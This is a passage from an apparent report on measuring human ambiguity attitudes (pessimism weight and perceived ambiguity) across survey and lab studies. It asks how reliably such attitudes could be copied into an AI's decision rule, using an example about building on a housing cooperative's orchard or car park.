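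Von Gaudecker, Wogrolly and Zimpelmann (2025) point out in *The Distribution and Relevance of Ambiguity Attitudes* that matching probabilities also remove the effect of any tendency to distort known odds. Someone may treat a known 10% chance as if it were 15%, but her answer is still a known chance. Any insensitivity this method finds is therefore in addition to the insensitivity people show when they know the odds.

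### From three answers to two numbers

The scoring rule predicts what the matching probability should be. Let *p* be the *reference probability* of winning from Box U, meaning the respondent's best estimate. The expected value of the bet is *p* × *u*. Its worst case is a box with no winning balls, worth 0, and its best case is a box with nothing else, worth *u*. Putting these into the rule gives:

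V = (1 − δ) × *p* × *u* + δ × [α × 0 + (1 − α) × *u*]

At the point of indifference, V equals *m* × *u*. Dividing both sides by *u* leaves:

***m* = (1 − δ)*p* + δ(1 − α)**

One answer isn't enough to determine both α and δ. If *p* is 0.5, a matching probability of 0.476 could come from someone with an α of 0.56 and a δ of 0.40, or from someone who is completely pessimistic (α = 1) but perceives hardly any ambiguity (a δ of about 0.05).

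Dimmock and colleagues therefore asked two more sets of questions, in which the balls came in ten colours. In one, a single colour won, so *p* was 0.1. In the other, nine of the ten colours won, so *p* was 0.9. If we plot the matching probabilities against *p*, the formula predicts a straight line with a slope of 1 − δ that meets the vertical axis at δ(1 − α). The line that best fitted the Americans' answers had a slope of 0.596 and an intercept of 0.177, so:

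- δ = 1 − 0.596 = 0.404
- α = 1 − 0.177 ÷ 0.404 = 0.562

With these values rounded to 0.40 and 0.56, the formula gives the following answers:

| Reference probability | Range of probabilities considered | Matching probability | Attitude shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.06 to 0.46 | 0.236 | seeking |
| 0.5 | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.476 | slightly averse |
| 0.9 | 0.54 to 0.94 | 0.716 | averse |

The respondents' average answers were very close to these, at 0.241, 0.482 and 0.710.

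The same pessimism weight, α, can make a person seek ambiguity in one bet and avoid it in another. When one colour in ten wins, the unknown box can have at most 10 fewer winning balls than expected, but it could have up to 90 more. The range of probabilities therefore extends much further above *p* than below it, and the best case raises the evaluation. Under the formula, a person avoids the unknown box only if α is greater than 1 − *p*, which means above 0.9 for the rare event but only above 0.1 for the likely one. So a person who prefers the unknown box in a bet on a rare event isn't necessarily an optimist.

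### Bets on real events

An experimenter can assume that people think each colour of ball equally likely, but can't make the same assumption about real events. If someone's matching probability for a sharp rise in share prices is 0.36, she may think a rise unlikely, or she may think it quite likely but dislike the ambiguity.

Baillon, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring Ambiguity Attitudes for All (Natural) Events*, introduced two indexes that solve this problem. The experimenter divides everything that could happen into three events, then measures a matching probability for each event and for its *complement*, which is the event not happening. We don't know how probable the person thinks each event is, but the three probabilities must add up to 1, and those of the complements must add up to 2. If S is the sum of the matching probabilities for the three events and C is the sum for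 their complements, the formula gives:

- S = (1 − δ) + 3δ(1 − α)
- C = 2(1 − δ) + 3δ(1 − α)

The person's beliefs have disappeared. Subtracting S from C leaves 1 − δ, and adding the two gives a measure of aversion:

- **insensitivity = 1 − (C − S)**, which equals δ
- **aversion = 1 − (S + C) ÷ 3**, which equals δ × (2α − 1)

Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2021), in *Belief hedges*, extended the idea to other sets of events in which the unknown beliefs cancel out.

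Von Gaudecker and colleagues used three such events in a Dutch survey about the Amsterdam stock index. Respondents chose between winning €20 if a €1,000 investment in the index reached a certain value after six months and winning €20 on a wheel of fortune with known odds. These were the average matching probabilities:

| Value after six months | Event | Complement |
|---|---|---|
| More than €1,100 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
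| Less than €950 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| €950 to €1,100 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Sum | 1.28 | 1.50 |

The insensitivity index is 1 − (1.50 − 1.28) = 0.78, and the aversion index is 1 − 2.78 ÷ 3, or about 0.07. The implied α is ½ + 0.073 ÷ (2 × 0.78), or about 0.55. This calculation only illustrates the method because it uses group averages. The α calculated from averaged answers can differ from the average of individual αs.

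Anyone who takes figures from this literature has to check what the symbols mean. Von Gaudecker and colleagues use α for half the aversion index, which would be about 0.037 here. Their *Online Appendix Accompanying* an earlier version of the study (2022) explains that this α equals δ × (pessimism weight − ½). A developer who mistook 0.037 for the pessimism weight would build an almost completely optimistic AI.

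The averages in the table are also inconsistent. People valued a bet on €950 to €1,100 at 0.56 but a bet on €1,100 or less at only 0.52, although the second bet wins whenever the first does. Such errors can look like insensitivity, because someone who answered at random would value events and their complements equally on average, so S would equal C and the insensitivity index would be 1. Median insensitivity was 0.82 when calculated from the indexes alone, but about 0.60 when von Gaudecker and colleagues used a statistical model that allows for random errors.

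The method works only for events whose outcomes somebody can eventually check, since the prizes depend on those outcomes. That rules out bets on value hypotheses, so a developer would have to measure the principals' attitude to ambiguity using other events and assume that it also applies to their values.

### Prices and the smooth rule

An older method measures a person's *certainty equivalent* for a bet, which is the sure sum that she finds exactly as good as the bet. If she would accept €6 in place of an even chance of €16, she is giving up €2 of expected value. When the bet is ambiguous, we can't tell from that bet alone how much of such a loss comes from a dislike of risk and how much from a dislike of ambiguity. The traditional solution is to subtract the certainty equivalent of a bet on an unknown urn from that of a bet on a known one. This assumes that people have no information about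 the unknown urn that makes them favour one colour.

Cubitt, van de Kuilen and Mukerji (2018), in *The strength of sensitivity to ambiguity*, also measured people's beliefs. They showed 88 students two bags, one with seven orange balls and three blue, and the other with three orange and seven blue. A third bag would get the contents of one of these two, depending on a numbered ball that the experimenters had drawn, unseen, from a black bag. The students had looked briefly inside the black bag, so they had some idea which contents were more likely. They set prices for four bets that paid €16: one on orange from each of the two known bags, and one on each colour from the third bag.

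Cubitt and colleagues used the prices for the known bags to infer each student's attitude to risk. They used the other prices to estimate the student's beliefs and attitude to ambiguity under the smooth rule, which the climate economists also used. They then calculated an *ambiguity premium*, which is the price that an ambiguity-neutral person with the same beliefs and attitude to risk would set, minus the price the student set. The premium averaged about 7% of a bet's expected value.

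Their version of the rule has the same form as the cautious score that Hahami and colleagues apply to reward models. Suppose a student is neutral about risk and thinks the two possible contents equally likely. A bet on orange is worth €11.20 with one set of contents and €4.80 with the other, so a student who is also neutral about ambiguity would price it at €8. A student with the experiment's median ambiguity coefficient, 0.079, would price it at about €7.60.

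A rule that used only the worst and best cases (δ = 1) would produce the same price with an α of about 0.56. But if the prize were €160 and the coefficient stayed the same, the student's price would be about €57 instead of €80, and the rule would need an α of 0.86 to match it. The coefficient therefore can't be converted into α in a fixed way, and Cubitt and colleagues warn against comparing the two. They prefer the premium because it is a sum of money whichever rule a researcher uses to calculate it.

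Unlike the α rule, the smooth rule reduces a worst case's influence to zero as its probability approaches zero, which is an advantage for an AI. But the smooth coefficient depends on the scale of utility, a problem that Dembo and colleagues also describe. In the example above, counting in cents instead of euros would divide the coefficient by 100. So, like the coefficient in the climate model, a smooth coefficient measured with money bets can't be applied directly to an AI's value scores.

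### Suspicion and hedging

A person who distrusts the experimenters can look like a pessimist. Suppose a respondent is neutral about ambiguity but suspects that the experimenters have made whatever she bets on 10% less likely to win. Her matching probabilities for the three kinds of box would be 0.09, 0.45 and 0.81. The line through them has a slope of 0.9 and an intercept of zero, which gives a δ of 0.10 and an α of 1. An AI that copied her α would be completely pessimistic about her values only because she distrusted the experimenters.

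Dimmock and colleagues checked for suspicion of rigging in an extra survey of 500 people, half of whom could change the winning colour. That option should have reassured anyone who suspected a shortage of purple balls, but fewer than 1% of those who had it used it, and the two groups' answers didn't differ significantly. Cubitt and colleagues made bets on orange and blue equally likely to be paid, so rigging the bag wouldn't have saved them money. Bets on a stock index avoid most of the problem, because a survey company can't rig the market.

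Hedging is harder to prevent. Most experimenters ask several questions but pay for only one, chosen at random. Suppose one question offers a bet on red from a bag with an unknown mixture of red and blue chips, and another offers a bet on blue from the same bag. If *r* is the share of red chips, someone who takes both bets wins with probability ½ × *r* + ½ × (1 − *r*) = ½, whatever the mixture. The random choice of question removes the ambiguity, so even someone strongly averse to ambiguity can take both bets and look neutral.

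*Randomize at Your Own Risk* (Baillon, Halevy and Li, 2022) tested whether people do this. More than 400 subjects chose between a bag with known contents that paid €10 and a bag with unknown contents that paid €10.20, so choosing the known bag meant giving up a little money to avoid ambiguity. About half did so when they faced only one choice. When they faced two or six choices and only one would be paid, the share who consistently avoided ambiguity was 25% to 29%. This suggests that about half of the averse subjects treated the choices as a single decision.

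One possible remedy is to select the question that counts before people choose, as Baillon, Halevy and Li proposed in *Experimental Elicitation of Ambiguity Attitude Using the Random Incentive System*. This didn't help in the 2022 experiment, where subjects drew a sealed envelope containing their question at the start. Von Gaudecker and colleagues used a similar precaution in the Dutch survey and argue that their respondents did little hedging. The method for real events still seems especially vulnerable to hedging, since it asks people to bet both on and against every event.

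Hedging would make people look less averse to ambiguity than they are, so an AI that copied their measured attitude could be bolder than they would like. Asking each person only one question avoids this problem but can't separate α from δ.

### Mistakes, small prizes and rare events

Individual answers are also unreliable. Dimmock and colleagues included two check questions, which offered Box K with a chance of winning 10 percentage points above or below the respondent's own matching probability. About 42% of respondents contradicted themselves at least once. The 1,232 people who passed both checks had an average α of 0.55 and an average δ of 0.45, close to the figures for the full sample. But a developer who wants to copy one user's attitude can't rely on errors averaging out.

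The error in α is largest for people who are nearly neutral, because calculating α involves dividing by δ, which is small for them. With a δ of 0.40 and an intercept of 0.20, α is 0.50, and an error of 0.02 in the intercept moves it only to 0.45 or 0.55. With a δ of 0.05 and an intercept of 0.025, α is also 0.50, but the same error moves it to 0.10 or 0.90. The error in α matters little if the AI also uses the person's small δ, but it could matter a lot if the AI combines the person's α with a larger δ based on its own doubts.

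The prizes were small, at $15 in the American survey and €20 in the Dutch one. The value of the prize cancels out of the formula for matching probabilities, so using the formula means assuming that people would have the same α for $15 as for their life savings. The smooth rule implies something different, as the €160 bet shows. The American survey also included a question about losing $15, but the loss was hypothetical because Dimmock and colleagues worried that giving people money to lose might make them bolder.

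Extending the line to very rare events is riskier still. With the average American α and δ, the formula gives a one-in-a-million event a matching probability of nearly 0.18, provided the person thinks it possible at all. Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu (2018), in *Zooming in on ambiguity attitudes*, measured attitudes to very unlikely events directly. People overweighted these events, but more strongly when an event stood alone than when it was part of a larger one. A single straight line doesn't capture this difference, so a developer shouldn't assume that a weight measured at a probability of one in ten also applies to a very unlikely catastrophe.

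### Can α and δ be separated?

All the estimates of α above depend on an assumption about which probabilities people consider. Suppose someone's matching probability is 0.45 both for an event and for its complement. Each of these explanations fits her answers exactly:

| Range of probabilities she considers | Her α |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.55 |
| 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 1 |

These differences change the AI's choice in the orchard example. An AI with a δ of 0.40 builds on the orchard if α is below 0.60, so it would build there under the first explanation of her answers and use the car park under the other two.

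Dimmock and colleagues deal with this by assuming that the range runs from (1 − δ)*p* to (1 − δ)*p* + δ. They also tested a range that extends equally far on either side of *p*. That range would give the line through the matching probabilities a slope of 1, and the actual slope of 0.596 rules it out, but this doesn't prove that the range they assumed is right.

Some studies don't estimate α and δ separately. Dimmock and colleagues describe their α of 0.56 as similar to the 0.515 that Ahn and colleagues estimated from an investment experiment, which Dembo and colleagues later reanalysed. Ahn and colleagues used a rule with a single number for ambiguity, which in effect sets δ to 1. On that scale, the American values become ½ + 0.40 × 0.06 = 0.524. The two results are therefore even closer than they seem, but an AI that combined an α of 0.524 with a δ of 0.40 would count δ twice.

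Abdellaoui, Colo and Hill (2026), in *Eliciting Multiple Prior Beliefs*, found a way to measure the range without assuming its shape. They object that earlier methods start from a precise probability and build a range around it, which is least plausible when people are most uncertain. Their method uses urns with partly known contents. For example, if an urn has at least 40% red balls and at least 40% blue ones, the chance of drawing red is between 0.40 and 0.60.

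The experimenter looks for an urn that makes a person indifferent between betting on the event and betting on red, and also between betting against the event and betting on blue. If the person applies the same α to the urn as to the event, her range for the event must be the same as the urn's range for red. The experimenter can then calculate α from an ordinary matching probability. If her range is 0.40 to 0.60 and her matching probability is 0.45, α is (0.60 − 0.45) ÷ (0.60 − 0.40) = 0.75. In a 2021 version of the paper, Abdellaoui and colleagues describe their measurement of α as the first that fully controls for beliefs.

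In an experiment with a bag of coloured chips, people's measured ranges shifted towards the sample they had seen and were narrower when the sample was larger. These ranges were broadly similar to the ones people gave when asked directly, although the stated ranges tended to be wider when people had plenty of information.

The method is least precise when α is close to ½, because a person who weights the worst and best cases equally responds only to the middle of a range, not its width. At an α of 0.56, if the values she puts on betting for and against the event are together one percentage point too high, the estimated width of her range will be off by about eight points. Typical estimates of α are close to ½, so a developer might get a more precise figure by asking people to state their range and then measuring a matching probability, though stated ranges have errors too.

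## What the estimates show and how much people differ

Most estimates of the average pessimism weight, α, are slightly above ½. A population with an average near ½ can include many people who strongly dislike unknown odds and many who prefer them, so a developer could be wrong to conclude from the average that most people are close to neutral.

### How common is ambiguity aversion?

Dimmock and colleagues asked 3,258 members of the American Life Panel, a representative online survey panel of US households, about boxes of coloured balls. They analysed answers from the 2,991 who finished every question about ambiguity and spent at least two minutes on them. One of each person's choices about gains was played for real money, and 1,590 people won $15. The table shows what people chose when the known box offered the same chance of winning as their best estimate for the unknown box.

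| Bet | Chose the known box (averse) | Indifferent (neutral) | Chose the unknown box (seeking) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win if one colour in ten is drawn | 18.5% | 21.5% | 60.0% |
| Win if one colour in two is drawn | 52.4% | 9.9% | 37.7% |
| Win if any of nine colours in ten is drawn | 57.7% | 12.8% | 29.5% |
| Lose if one colour in two is drawn | 33.6% | 26.9% | 39.6% |

In the standard two-colour bet, only about half of Americans avoided ambiguity, and more than a third preferred it. When winning was unlikely, a clear majority preferred the ambiguous option.

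Aversion was more common in an earlier survey of 666 Dutch people by Stephen Dimmock, Roy Kouwenberg and Peter Wakker, who report that 68% were averse, 10% neutral and 22% seeking. They also cite surveys in which 52% of 1,686 Italian bank customers and 57% of 92 Ethiopian farmers were averse. Laboratory results are similar on the whole. *Decision Theory with a Hilbert Space as Possibility Space* (2017) cites a review by Jörg Oechssler and Alex Roomets of 39 experiments, in which the median share of averse subjects was 59%. There are exceptions, such as the persuasion experiment described earlier, in which most subjects were neutral.

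In these shares, someone who would accept slightly worse odds to avoid the unknown box counts the same as someone who would accept far worse odds. The typical American's aversion was weak, since the median matching probability for the two-colour bet was 47%. But individual answers ranged from 3% to 94%.

### How strong is it on average?

The American estimate of the average α, 0.56, has a standard error of about 0.007, so chance is very unlikely to explain why it is above ½. Dimmock and colleagues compare it with an estimate of 0.556 for Chinese investors by Potamites and Zhang, who didn't estimate perceived ambiguity, δ, separately. If we treat the Chinese figure as assuming a δ of 1, it is equivalent to an α of about 0.64 with a δ of 0.40. That α would be enough to save the orchard, but the American one isn't.

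In *Off the charts*, l'Haridon, Vieider and colleagues (2018) studied 2,939 university students in 30 countries. The students set prices for bets on two urns, each holding eight numbered balls. The known urn held one ball for each number from 1 to 8. The unknown urn could hold any mixture of those numbers, including repeats. A typical bet paid the local equivalent of €20 if the ball drawn had one of the winning numbers. The *ambiguity premium* in this experiment was a student's price for a bet on the known urn minus their price for the same bet on the unknown urn, as a share of the prize.

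The premium for gains averaged about 8% of the prize, and the average student was averse to ambiguity in every country. The Americans in the household panel gave up only about 2 percentage points of winning probability, averaged over their three bets. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because one comes from prices and the other from matching probabilities, but the students seem to have been considerably more averse.

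The two studies also differ on rare events. The Americans preferred the unknown box when winning was unlikely, but the students were roughly neutral about unlikely gains and became more averse as the chance of winning rose. This difference has a large effect on α because, under the scoring rule, people switch from seeking ambiguity to avoiding it when the chance of winning passes 1 − α. The rate at which their premium rises with that chance is δ. The Americans switched at about 0.44, which gives an α of 0.56. When l'Haridon and colleagues fitted a straight line to the students' premiums, it rose by 0.168 per unit of probability and reached zero where the chance of winning was almost exactly zero. If the students valued each euro equally, their δ was about 0.17 and their α about 0.99.

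L'Haridon and colleagues didn't estimate α themselves, and a line with a jump in the middle fits their data better, so this calculation is rough. Still, an α of 0.99 is very different from 0.56. The studies agree much better on the scale used earlier for Ahn and colleagues' result, with δ set to 1 and a combined weight of ½ + δ × (α − ½) on the worst case:

| Data | δ | α | Combined weight |
|---|---|---|---|
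| American panel | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Students in 30 countries (rough calculation) | 0.17 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Investment experiment by Ahn and colleagues | set to 1 | 0.515 | 0.515 |
| Chinese investors | set to 1 | 0.556 | 0.556 |

The combined weight shows how people value an even bet. A weight of 0.58, for example, means they treat it like a known 42% chance. All four groups treat an even bet like a known chance modestly below 50%. The studies disagree on how much of this comes from distrusting the probabilities and how much from a negative attitude to that distrust.

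An AI using either the American or the students' pair of values would build on the orchard, because that plan is worth about 43 points with the American values and about 50 with the students', compared with 40 for the car park. But if a developer combined the students' α of 0.99 with a δ of 0.40, the orchard plan would be worth only about 9 points. A human α is therefore hard to interpret without the δ that researchers estimated with it.

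Differences in study design may explain why only the Americans sought ambiguity when winning was unlikely. The Americans compared the known and unknown boxes side by side, which tends to strengthen attitudes to ambiguity, while the students priced all the bets on the known urn before they saw the unknown one. L'Haridon and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people began to seek ambiguity in unlikely bets only when the prizes doubled. If these explanations are right, neither value of α is a fixed property of the participants.

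### Gains and losses

The American survey also asked people to imagine losing $15. When the chance of losing was one in two, slightly more people preferred the unknown box than avoided it. On average, people were mildly averse to ambiguity for gains (estimated α of 0.56) but mildly preferred it for losses (0.46).

L'Haridon and colleagues tested losses with real money by giving students €20 that they could lose. The students were still averse to ambiguity on average, but their premium was only about 3% of the amount at stake, compared with 8% for gains. Students in Nigeria sought ambiguity when facing losses, while those in countries including Peru, Tunisia and the United Kingdom couldn't be distinguished from neutral. Both studies found less aversion to ambiguity about losses than about gains, but their results differ on whether people, on average, seek ambiguity when facing losses.

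Even in the American data, people who were more averse to ambiguity for gains also tended to be slightly more averse to it for losses, with a correlation of 0.25. The average attitude reversed because the whole distribution shifted, so a developer couldn't predict someone's attitude to losses by reversing their attitude to gains.

An AI that copied both attitudes would also need a rule for what counts as a loss. Compared with the cooperative today, cutting down the orchard is a loss and new flats are a gain. But if members already expect the flats, failing to build them could also be a loss. Experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter decides what people start with.

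### Opposite attitudes behind one average

Dimmock and colleagues first estimated a single α for everyone, then let each person have a different one. In the second model, people's answers vary around the common line with a standard deviation of 0.123. Dividing this by the δ of 0.404 gives a standard deviation of about 0.30 for α, five times the distance between the average α and ½.

If α has a bell-shaped distribution, about 42% of Americans have an α below ½ and 58% have one above it. About 45% are above 0.60, the switching point in the orchard example. An AI that copied each American in turn, with a δ of 0.40, would therefore use the car park for nearly half of them and build on the orchard for the rest. (The bell shape is only an approximation, because it puts about one person in ten outside the possible range of 0 to 1.)

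The average may also match no individual. Suppose six of the cooperative's ten members have an α of 0.90 and four have an α of 0.05. The average is 0.56, the same as for Americans. With a δ of 0.40, the orchard plan is worth 16 points to each of the six and 84 points to each of the four, while the car park is worth 40 to everyone. An AI that used the average would value the orchard plan at about 43 points and narrowly choose to build there. Yet none of the members thinks the choice is close, and six of them favour the car park by their own weights. Averaging might still be a fair compromise, but the average alone doesn't show that the members disagree.

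Dembo and colleagues found a narrower spread when they reanalysed the investment experiment by Ahn and colleagues. Each of the 154 subjects divided a budget among three assets in each of 50 rounds, and each asset paid out in a different state of the world. One state had a known probability of one third, and the other two shared the remaining two thirds in an unknown proportion. Subjects could avoid the ambiguity by holding equal amounts of the two uncertain assets. For example, someone who held 30 units of each had a two-thirds chance of receiving 30 tokens from them, however the probability was divided.

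The best-fitting weight was rarely below 0.45 and was below 0.65 for nearly everyone. The rule sets δ to 1, so these weights are on the combined scale, where 0.60 is equivalent to an α of 0.75 with a δ of 0.40. Comparing them directly with the American panel's α values would exaggerate how much more closely the laboratory subjects agreed. On the combined scale, about two thirds of the Americans would be between 0.40 and 0.65. The laboratory subjects still differed less from one another, and few of them sought ambiguity strongly. Part of the reason may be that when several weights fitted a subject equally well, Dembo and colleagues recorded the one closest to ½.

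They also tested whether each person's choices were better explained by the α-maxmin rule or by the person treating the three states as equally likely without necessarily maximising expected utility. Someone of the second kind might, for instance, give extra weight to whichever asset paid least, even if it was the one with known odds. The α-maxmin rule fitted better for 42.9% of subjects, the equal-likelihood explanation fitted better for 44.8%, and the two tied for the remaining 12.3%.

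This matters for copying because a fitting procedure will produce a value of α for everyone, whether or not the rule describes them well. People in the second group may be cautious about low payoffs in general and have no separate attitude to unknown probabilities. An AI that copied their α would treat that general caution as if it were specifically about ambiguity. Some subjects need neither explanation. The original analysis by Ahn and colleagues, *Estimating ambiguity aversion in a portfolio choice experiment*, couldn't reject ordinary expected utility for a majority of subjects.

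### Who is more averse?

Facts such as age and education are only weakly related to people's attitudes to ambiguity, and the direction of the relationship often changes between studies. A developer with millions of users is therefore unlikely to estimate their attitudes well from such facts.

Studies differ on the effect of sex. In the American panel, men's α was 0.07 to 0.08 higher than women's, depending on the version of the analysis. In the 30-country experiment, women were slightly more averse to ambiguity about gains, but men and women did not differ on losses. The Dutch survey found no clear effect of sex.

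The results for income conflict as well. Lam, Paskewitz and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing descriptive and theoretical models of decision-making under uncertainty*, asked 74 adults in and around New Haven, Connecticut, what they would pay for a ticket that won $30 if a red chip was drawn from a bag of 100 chips, only some of which they could see. Those from higher-income households were more averse to ambiguity. The sample was small and 80% male, and the data date from 2014 and 2015. Lam and colleagues cite two Dutch studies that found less aversion among richer people. The American panel showed no clear relationship between α and income.

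Americans with a college degree were more averse to ambiguity than those whose education ended with high school, with an α about 0.09 to 0.10 higher, and they perceived more ambiguity. Dimmock and colleagues take this as evidence that aversion isn't just due to poor reasoning, which fits the earlier finding that many people who combine probabilities correctly still dislike unknown odds. Older Americans were less averse. Their α was lower by about 0.002 for each year of age, or 0.08 over 40 years. The survey can't separate the effects of aging from differences between generations.

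All these characteristics together explain very little. L'Haridon and colleagues report that personal characteristics explain 2.6% of the variation in the American answers and between 2.2% and 5.4% in the Dutch ones. In their own data, sex, age, grades, subject of study and cultural attitudes explained about 3% of the differences between students in the same country. Explaining 3% of the variation would reduce a standard deviation of 0.300 only to 0.295, so a developer would learn almost nothing about a user's α from knowing all of these things.

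Nationality isn't much more useful, because differences between countries made up less than 1% of the total variation in the students' answers. Average premiums differed between countries, and students in richer countries were more averse to ambiguity about gains. L'Haridon and colleagues explained 85% of the national differences for gains and 45% for losses using about a dozen factors, such as income, legal history, genetic diversity and distance from the equator. Those figures are less impressive than they sound, because so many factors were used to explain differences among only 30 countries. All the subjects were students, usually from a single university in each country.

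In the American panel, the order of the questions mattered about as much as any personal characteristic. The half of respondents who answered questions about known odds before they saw the ambiguous boxes had a higher α, by 0.07 in one version of the analysis and by 0.125 in another. The larger figure would put one half of the sample at about 0.50 and the other at about 0.62, on opposite sides of the switching point for the orchard. Dimmock and colleagues point to the known explanation that ambiguity bothers people more when they have just been thinking about something clearer. An AI developer would have to decide which order measures the attitude that the AI should copy.

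### How much of the spread is noise?

Some of the variation comes from people answering carelessly or changing their minds. L'Haridon and colleagues think noise explains much of their results. About 84% of the variation in their premiums for gains was between different answers from the same student, and the rest was between students. The chance of winning and each student's response to it explained 19% of the variation within students for gains and about 10% for losses. Similar models explained about 75% for prices of bets with known odds.

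That comparison exaggerates the problem. A neutral student who made no errors would pay seven times as much for a known seven-in-eight chance as for a known one-in-eight chance, so the odds would explain much of the variation in the student's prices. But the student's ambiguity premiums would all be zero, so there would be no variation in them for the odds to explain.

A fairer test compares a student's answers to nearly identical questions. L'Haridon and colleagues repeated two of the bets for gains, changing only the lower prize from nothing to €5. Students' premiums in the two versions correlated at 0.24 when the chance of the higher prize was one in eight and at 0.53 when it was seven in eight. For the prices of bets with known odds, the correlations were 0.44 and 0.69. Ambiguity attitudes were therefore noisier than attitudes to known odds, but the gap was much smaller than the one between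 19% and 75%.

Subtracting one price from another increases the noise. If each price has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 5% of the prize, the error in their difference has a standard deviation of about 7%, almost as large as the average premium. Matching probabilities avoid this subtraction, but they have errors too, since 42% of the Americans contradicted themselves on the check questions.

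We can estimate roughly how much noise remains after averaging a person's answers. Let *r* be the share of the variation in single answers that comes from stable differences between people, after allowing for the odds in each question. If errors on different questions are independent, the share of the variation in people's averages that reflects stable differences is:

***nr* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]**

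Here *n* is the number of answers. This share is the *reliability* of the average.

| | *r* | Answers per person (*n*) | Reliability of the average | Answers needed for a reliability of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American panel | 0.30 | 3 | 0.56 | 10 |
| Students in 30 countries, gains | 0.18 | 6 | 0.56 | 19 |

In both studies, slightly more than half of the apparent spread between people's averages reflects stable differences, and the rest is noise. The standard deviation of 0.30 for α already excludes this noise if the errors are independent, but they may not be. For example, the students always priced the known urn first, so a student who became tired or bored could have set lower prices for every bet on the unknown urn. That student would look consistently averse to ambiguity, and add to the apparent differences between people, without having any particular attitude to it.

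Zhu, Shou and Smithson (2025), in *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability*, suggest asking more questions and averaging the answers so that random errors cancel out. They mention 0.8 as a conventional standard for the correlation between repeated measurements. Asking 10 or 19 questions would be reasonable in an experiment but a nuisance in an app, and the answers would measure the attitude only in a single sitting. Attitudes measured months apart may differ more.

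The investment experiment, which had 50 choices per person, suggests that noise isn't the whole explanation. Dembo and colleagues simulated subjects who chose at random but were designed to be about as consistent with a single set of probabilities as the real subjects. Attitudes to ambiguity explained the real subjects' departures from a single set of probabilities better than they explained the simulated subjects' departures. For 80 of the 154 real subjects, models that allow for ambiguity improved on expected utility by more than the inconsistency that remained. For the other 74, the remaining inconsistency was at least as large as the improvement. When Dembo and colleagues repeated the comparison on random halves of each person's choices, 140 of the 154 fell clearly into one group or the other.

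In August 2026, Kratochvíl, Jiroušek and colleagues published 4,486 decisions by 246 participants in *An Anonymized Urn-Based Experimental Dataset on Decision-Making under Risk and Ambiguity*. The participants, mostly young adults, said how much they would stake on bets with known or partly known odds. The paper doesn't estimate anyone's attitude to ambiguity, but its data could help to separate noise from lasting differences, because 30 of the 43 online participants took part more than once, 15 of them four times.

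The stakes don't directly measure what each bet was worth to participants, though. In the online version, roughly the top half of participants by stake got to play each lottery, and their stakes came out of their earnings. Someone who wanted to play for its own sake therefore had a reason to stake more than the bet was worth to them. Comparing a person's stakes on known and unknown urns would remove some of this effect, but only if they wanted to play both equally.

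## Whether an attitude carries over to other uncertainties

A developer who has measured how someone bets on coloured balls still has to assume that the person would treat uncertainty about values the same way. Researchers have tested whether attitudes to ambiguity last from year to year, and whether they carry over from one subject to another, such as from share prices to the weather. If they didn't carry over between subjects like these, they would be unlikely to carry over to values.

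### From share prices to winter temperatures

The best evidence for copying human attitudes comes from the Dutch survey about the Amsterdam stock index. Von Gaudecker and colleagues questioned 2,177 people up to six times between November 2018 and May 2021. In November 2019 they also asked about the weather, using events such as the coming winter being at least 1°C warmer than the average of the previous five winters.

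They estimated each person's aversion, insensitivity and tendency to make random errors. The table shows how much of a difference between two people in one measurement reappeared, on average, in another. A figure of 1 means the whole difference reappeared.

| | Stocks, early to late waves | The same, corrected for errors | Stocks to weather | The same, corrected for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
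| Aversion | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 1.04 |
| Insensitivity | 0.36 | 0.97 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Random errors | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.83 |

If one person's aversion index is 0.20 higher than another's in an early wave, the gap in a later wave averages only 0.05 before any correction for errors. To correct for them, von Gaudecker and colleagues used the index in one early wave to predict the index in another, then used only the predictable part to forecast the later waves. This removes errors that differ from one wave to the next, and nearly all of the gap then persists.

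Aversion also seems to carry over fully from stocks to the weather, since the estimate of 1.04 is within the margin of error of 1. Insensitivity carries over less well, which makes sense if insensitivity reflects perceived ambiguity, because someone can know a lot about stocks and little about the weather.

The correction works only if people's errors in different waves are unrelated. Someone who misreads the questions in the same way every time would appear to have a stable attitude. The questions about stocks and the weather also had the same format and the same €20 prize, so part of what carried over may be how people answer this kind of question rather than their attitude to ambiguity.

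A developer also has to work with the uncorrected measurements. The attitude may last for years, but one questionnaire gives only a rough idea of it. If single sessions correlate at 0.25, it would take 12 sessions to reach a reliability of 0.8, by the formula used earlier.

### Which number carries over?

The aversion that carried over from stocks to the weather is the index δ × (2α − 1), where δ is perceived ambiguity, not α itself. As with the finance students who priced share options, α has to change if δ changes and the index stays the same.

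Suppose a member of the housing cooperative has a δ of 0.80 and an α of 0.57 when betting on shares. Her aversion index is 0.80 × 0.14 = 0.112. The AI, which has its own doubts about the members' values, uses a δ of 0.40. The car park plan is worth 40 points. If the AI copies her α, the orchard plan is worth about 42 points, so it builds on the orchard. If it copies her index instead, α has to be 0.64 and the orchard plan is worth about 37 points, so it chooses the car park.

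The Dutch results favour copying the index, but an AI can't always do this. As von Gaudecker and colleagues point out, perceived ambiguity limits how much aversion can matter. The index can't be larger than δ, because α can't be larger than 1. An AI that was nearly certain of its principals' values couldn't reproduce a strong aversion they had shown when betting on shares.

Von Gaudecker and colleagues also sorted people into four types, assuming that each person's attitudes stayed the same throughout. The last two columns below are rough calculations from the group averages, and the final one again uses a δ of 0.40 for the AI.

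| Type | Share of people | δ | Aversion index | Implied α | AI's choice if it copies α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near neutral | 30% | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.50 | orchard |
| Averse | 27% | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.71 | car park |
| Seeking | 23% | 0.64 | −0.11 | 0.42 | orchard |
| High noise | 20% | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.58 | orchard, narrowly |

People of the high-noise type were older and less numerate on average, and their answers are weak evidence of any attitude to ambiguity, so an AI that copied their α would mostly copy their mistakes. People of the near-neutral type were the most numerate and the best educated, but in the American survey people with degrees were more averse to ambiguity than those without.

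### Familiar and unfamiliar investments

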